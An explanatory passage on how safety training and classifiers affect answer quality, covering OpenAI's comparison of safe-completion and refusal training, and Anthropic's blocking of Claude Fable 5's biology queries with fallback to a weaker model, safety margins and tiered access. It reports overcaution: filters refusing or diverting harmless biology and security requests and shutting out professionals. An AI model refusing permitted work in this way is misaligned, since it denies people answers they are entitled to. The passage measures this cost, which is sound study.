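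OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and a version of GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half concerned illegal or harmful activities, so the results describe a difficult part of the traffic. Each model answered each prompt four times, and another model graded the answers.

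In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on other requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests about wrongdoing. The helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on malicious ones. A large gain on malicious requests is expected because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives can score 3.

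Those helpfulness averages include only answers the grader judged safe, so they may cover different prompts for different models. Suppose one model answers a difficult prompt unsafely, while another gives a safe partial answer that scores 3 and its other answers score 4. The prompt is left out of the first model's average but lowers the second's. The comparison could therefore underestimate the benefit of safe-completion training where it also improved safety.

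OpenAI also had people compare answers directly on 2,000 prompts about harmful or illegal activities, with three to five reviewers for each.

| Comparison | Share of answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. If ties count as half a win, as in the win rates used for stories, the models with safe-completion training score about 62% for both pairs of models. The controlled pair is the better evidence because GPT-5's advantage over o3 could partly come from its greater general ability.

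These win rates can't be compared with Redwood's 49%, because none of the OpenAI pairs included an unfiltered baseline. They measure how much better one kind of safety training is than the other, but not how much the safety limits still reduce quality.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that resembled dangerous requests. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point without reducing safety. OpenAI also graded the severity of the unsafe answers, and 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

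Researchers have since looked for ways to get constructive replies without retraining a model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. The aim is to make its refusals explain more and offer alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. This could make justified refusals more useful, but if the model refuses a harmless request by mistake, the user still wouldn't get the full answer they need.

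### Sending blocked requests to a less capable model

When a filter blocks an answer, the system can also pass the request to a less risky model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model whose knowledge of biology it considers potentially dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable Claude model. It chose this over delaying the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

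Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The effect on most users was small, but the figure is compatible with a biologist losing access to Fable 5 on almost every question about their work.

A blocked request lowers average quality less when the fallback is better. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of requests. If each blocked request gets a refusal that always loses to the unfiltered answer, average quality falls by 2.5 points. If a less capable model answers instead and wins 30% of the comparisons, average quality falls by only 1 point. The two models may answer an everyday health question almost equally well, but on a difficult research problem, the user may lose the ability they chose Fable 5 for.

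In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in more detail and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should benefit most. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Average quality could therefore improve a lot while quality for the worst-affected group hardly changes.

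Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers very likely to be harmless, as a "safety margin". A later model, Fable 5.1, has a wider margin for requests about computer security because it is more capable in that area, according to its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

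The fallback can differ even when the classifier is the same. According to Anthropic's support page, another Claude model may answer most of the queries that Fable's safeguards block, and the switch is meant to be visible to users. Developers who connect their own products to Fable have to set up a fallback themselves. Without one, according to a guide from Anthropic, a blocked request comes back as a refusal, as it also does when the fallback model is overloaded. A quality score measured in Anthropic's own app may therefore overstate the quality of the output in another company's product.

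Access can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology-related work. A vetted virologist and a student could send the same question and get different answers. The win rate then depends on both the prompt x and the user's level of access u, and can be written q(x, u).

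Tiered access can give verified users fuller answers to hard prompts without loosening the filter for everyone. Some requests are dangerous mainly because the developer doesn't know who is asking, and checking the user's identity and profession provides information that isn't in the prompt. But the checks only help people who can pass them, and an independent researcher or a student with a legitimate question may have no institution to vouch for them.

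The 95% figure from Fable's early sessions leaves out any biologists who avoided the model because it blocked their subject. A more informative test would use questions from working biologists, including those who had stopped using Fable 5. Experts would compare the answers given at each level of access with those of the unfiltered model. They would need clearance because the unfiltered answers might be dangerous.
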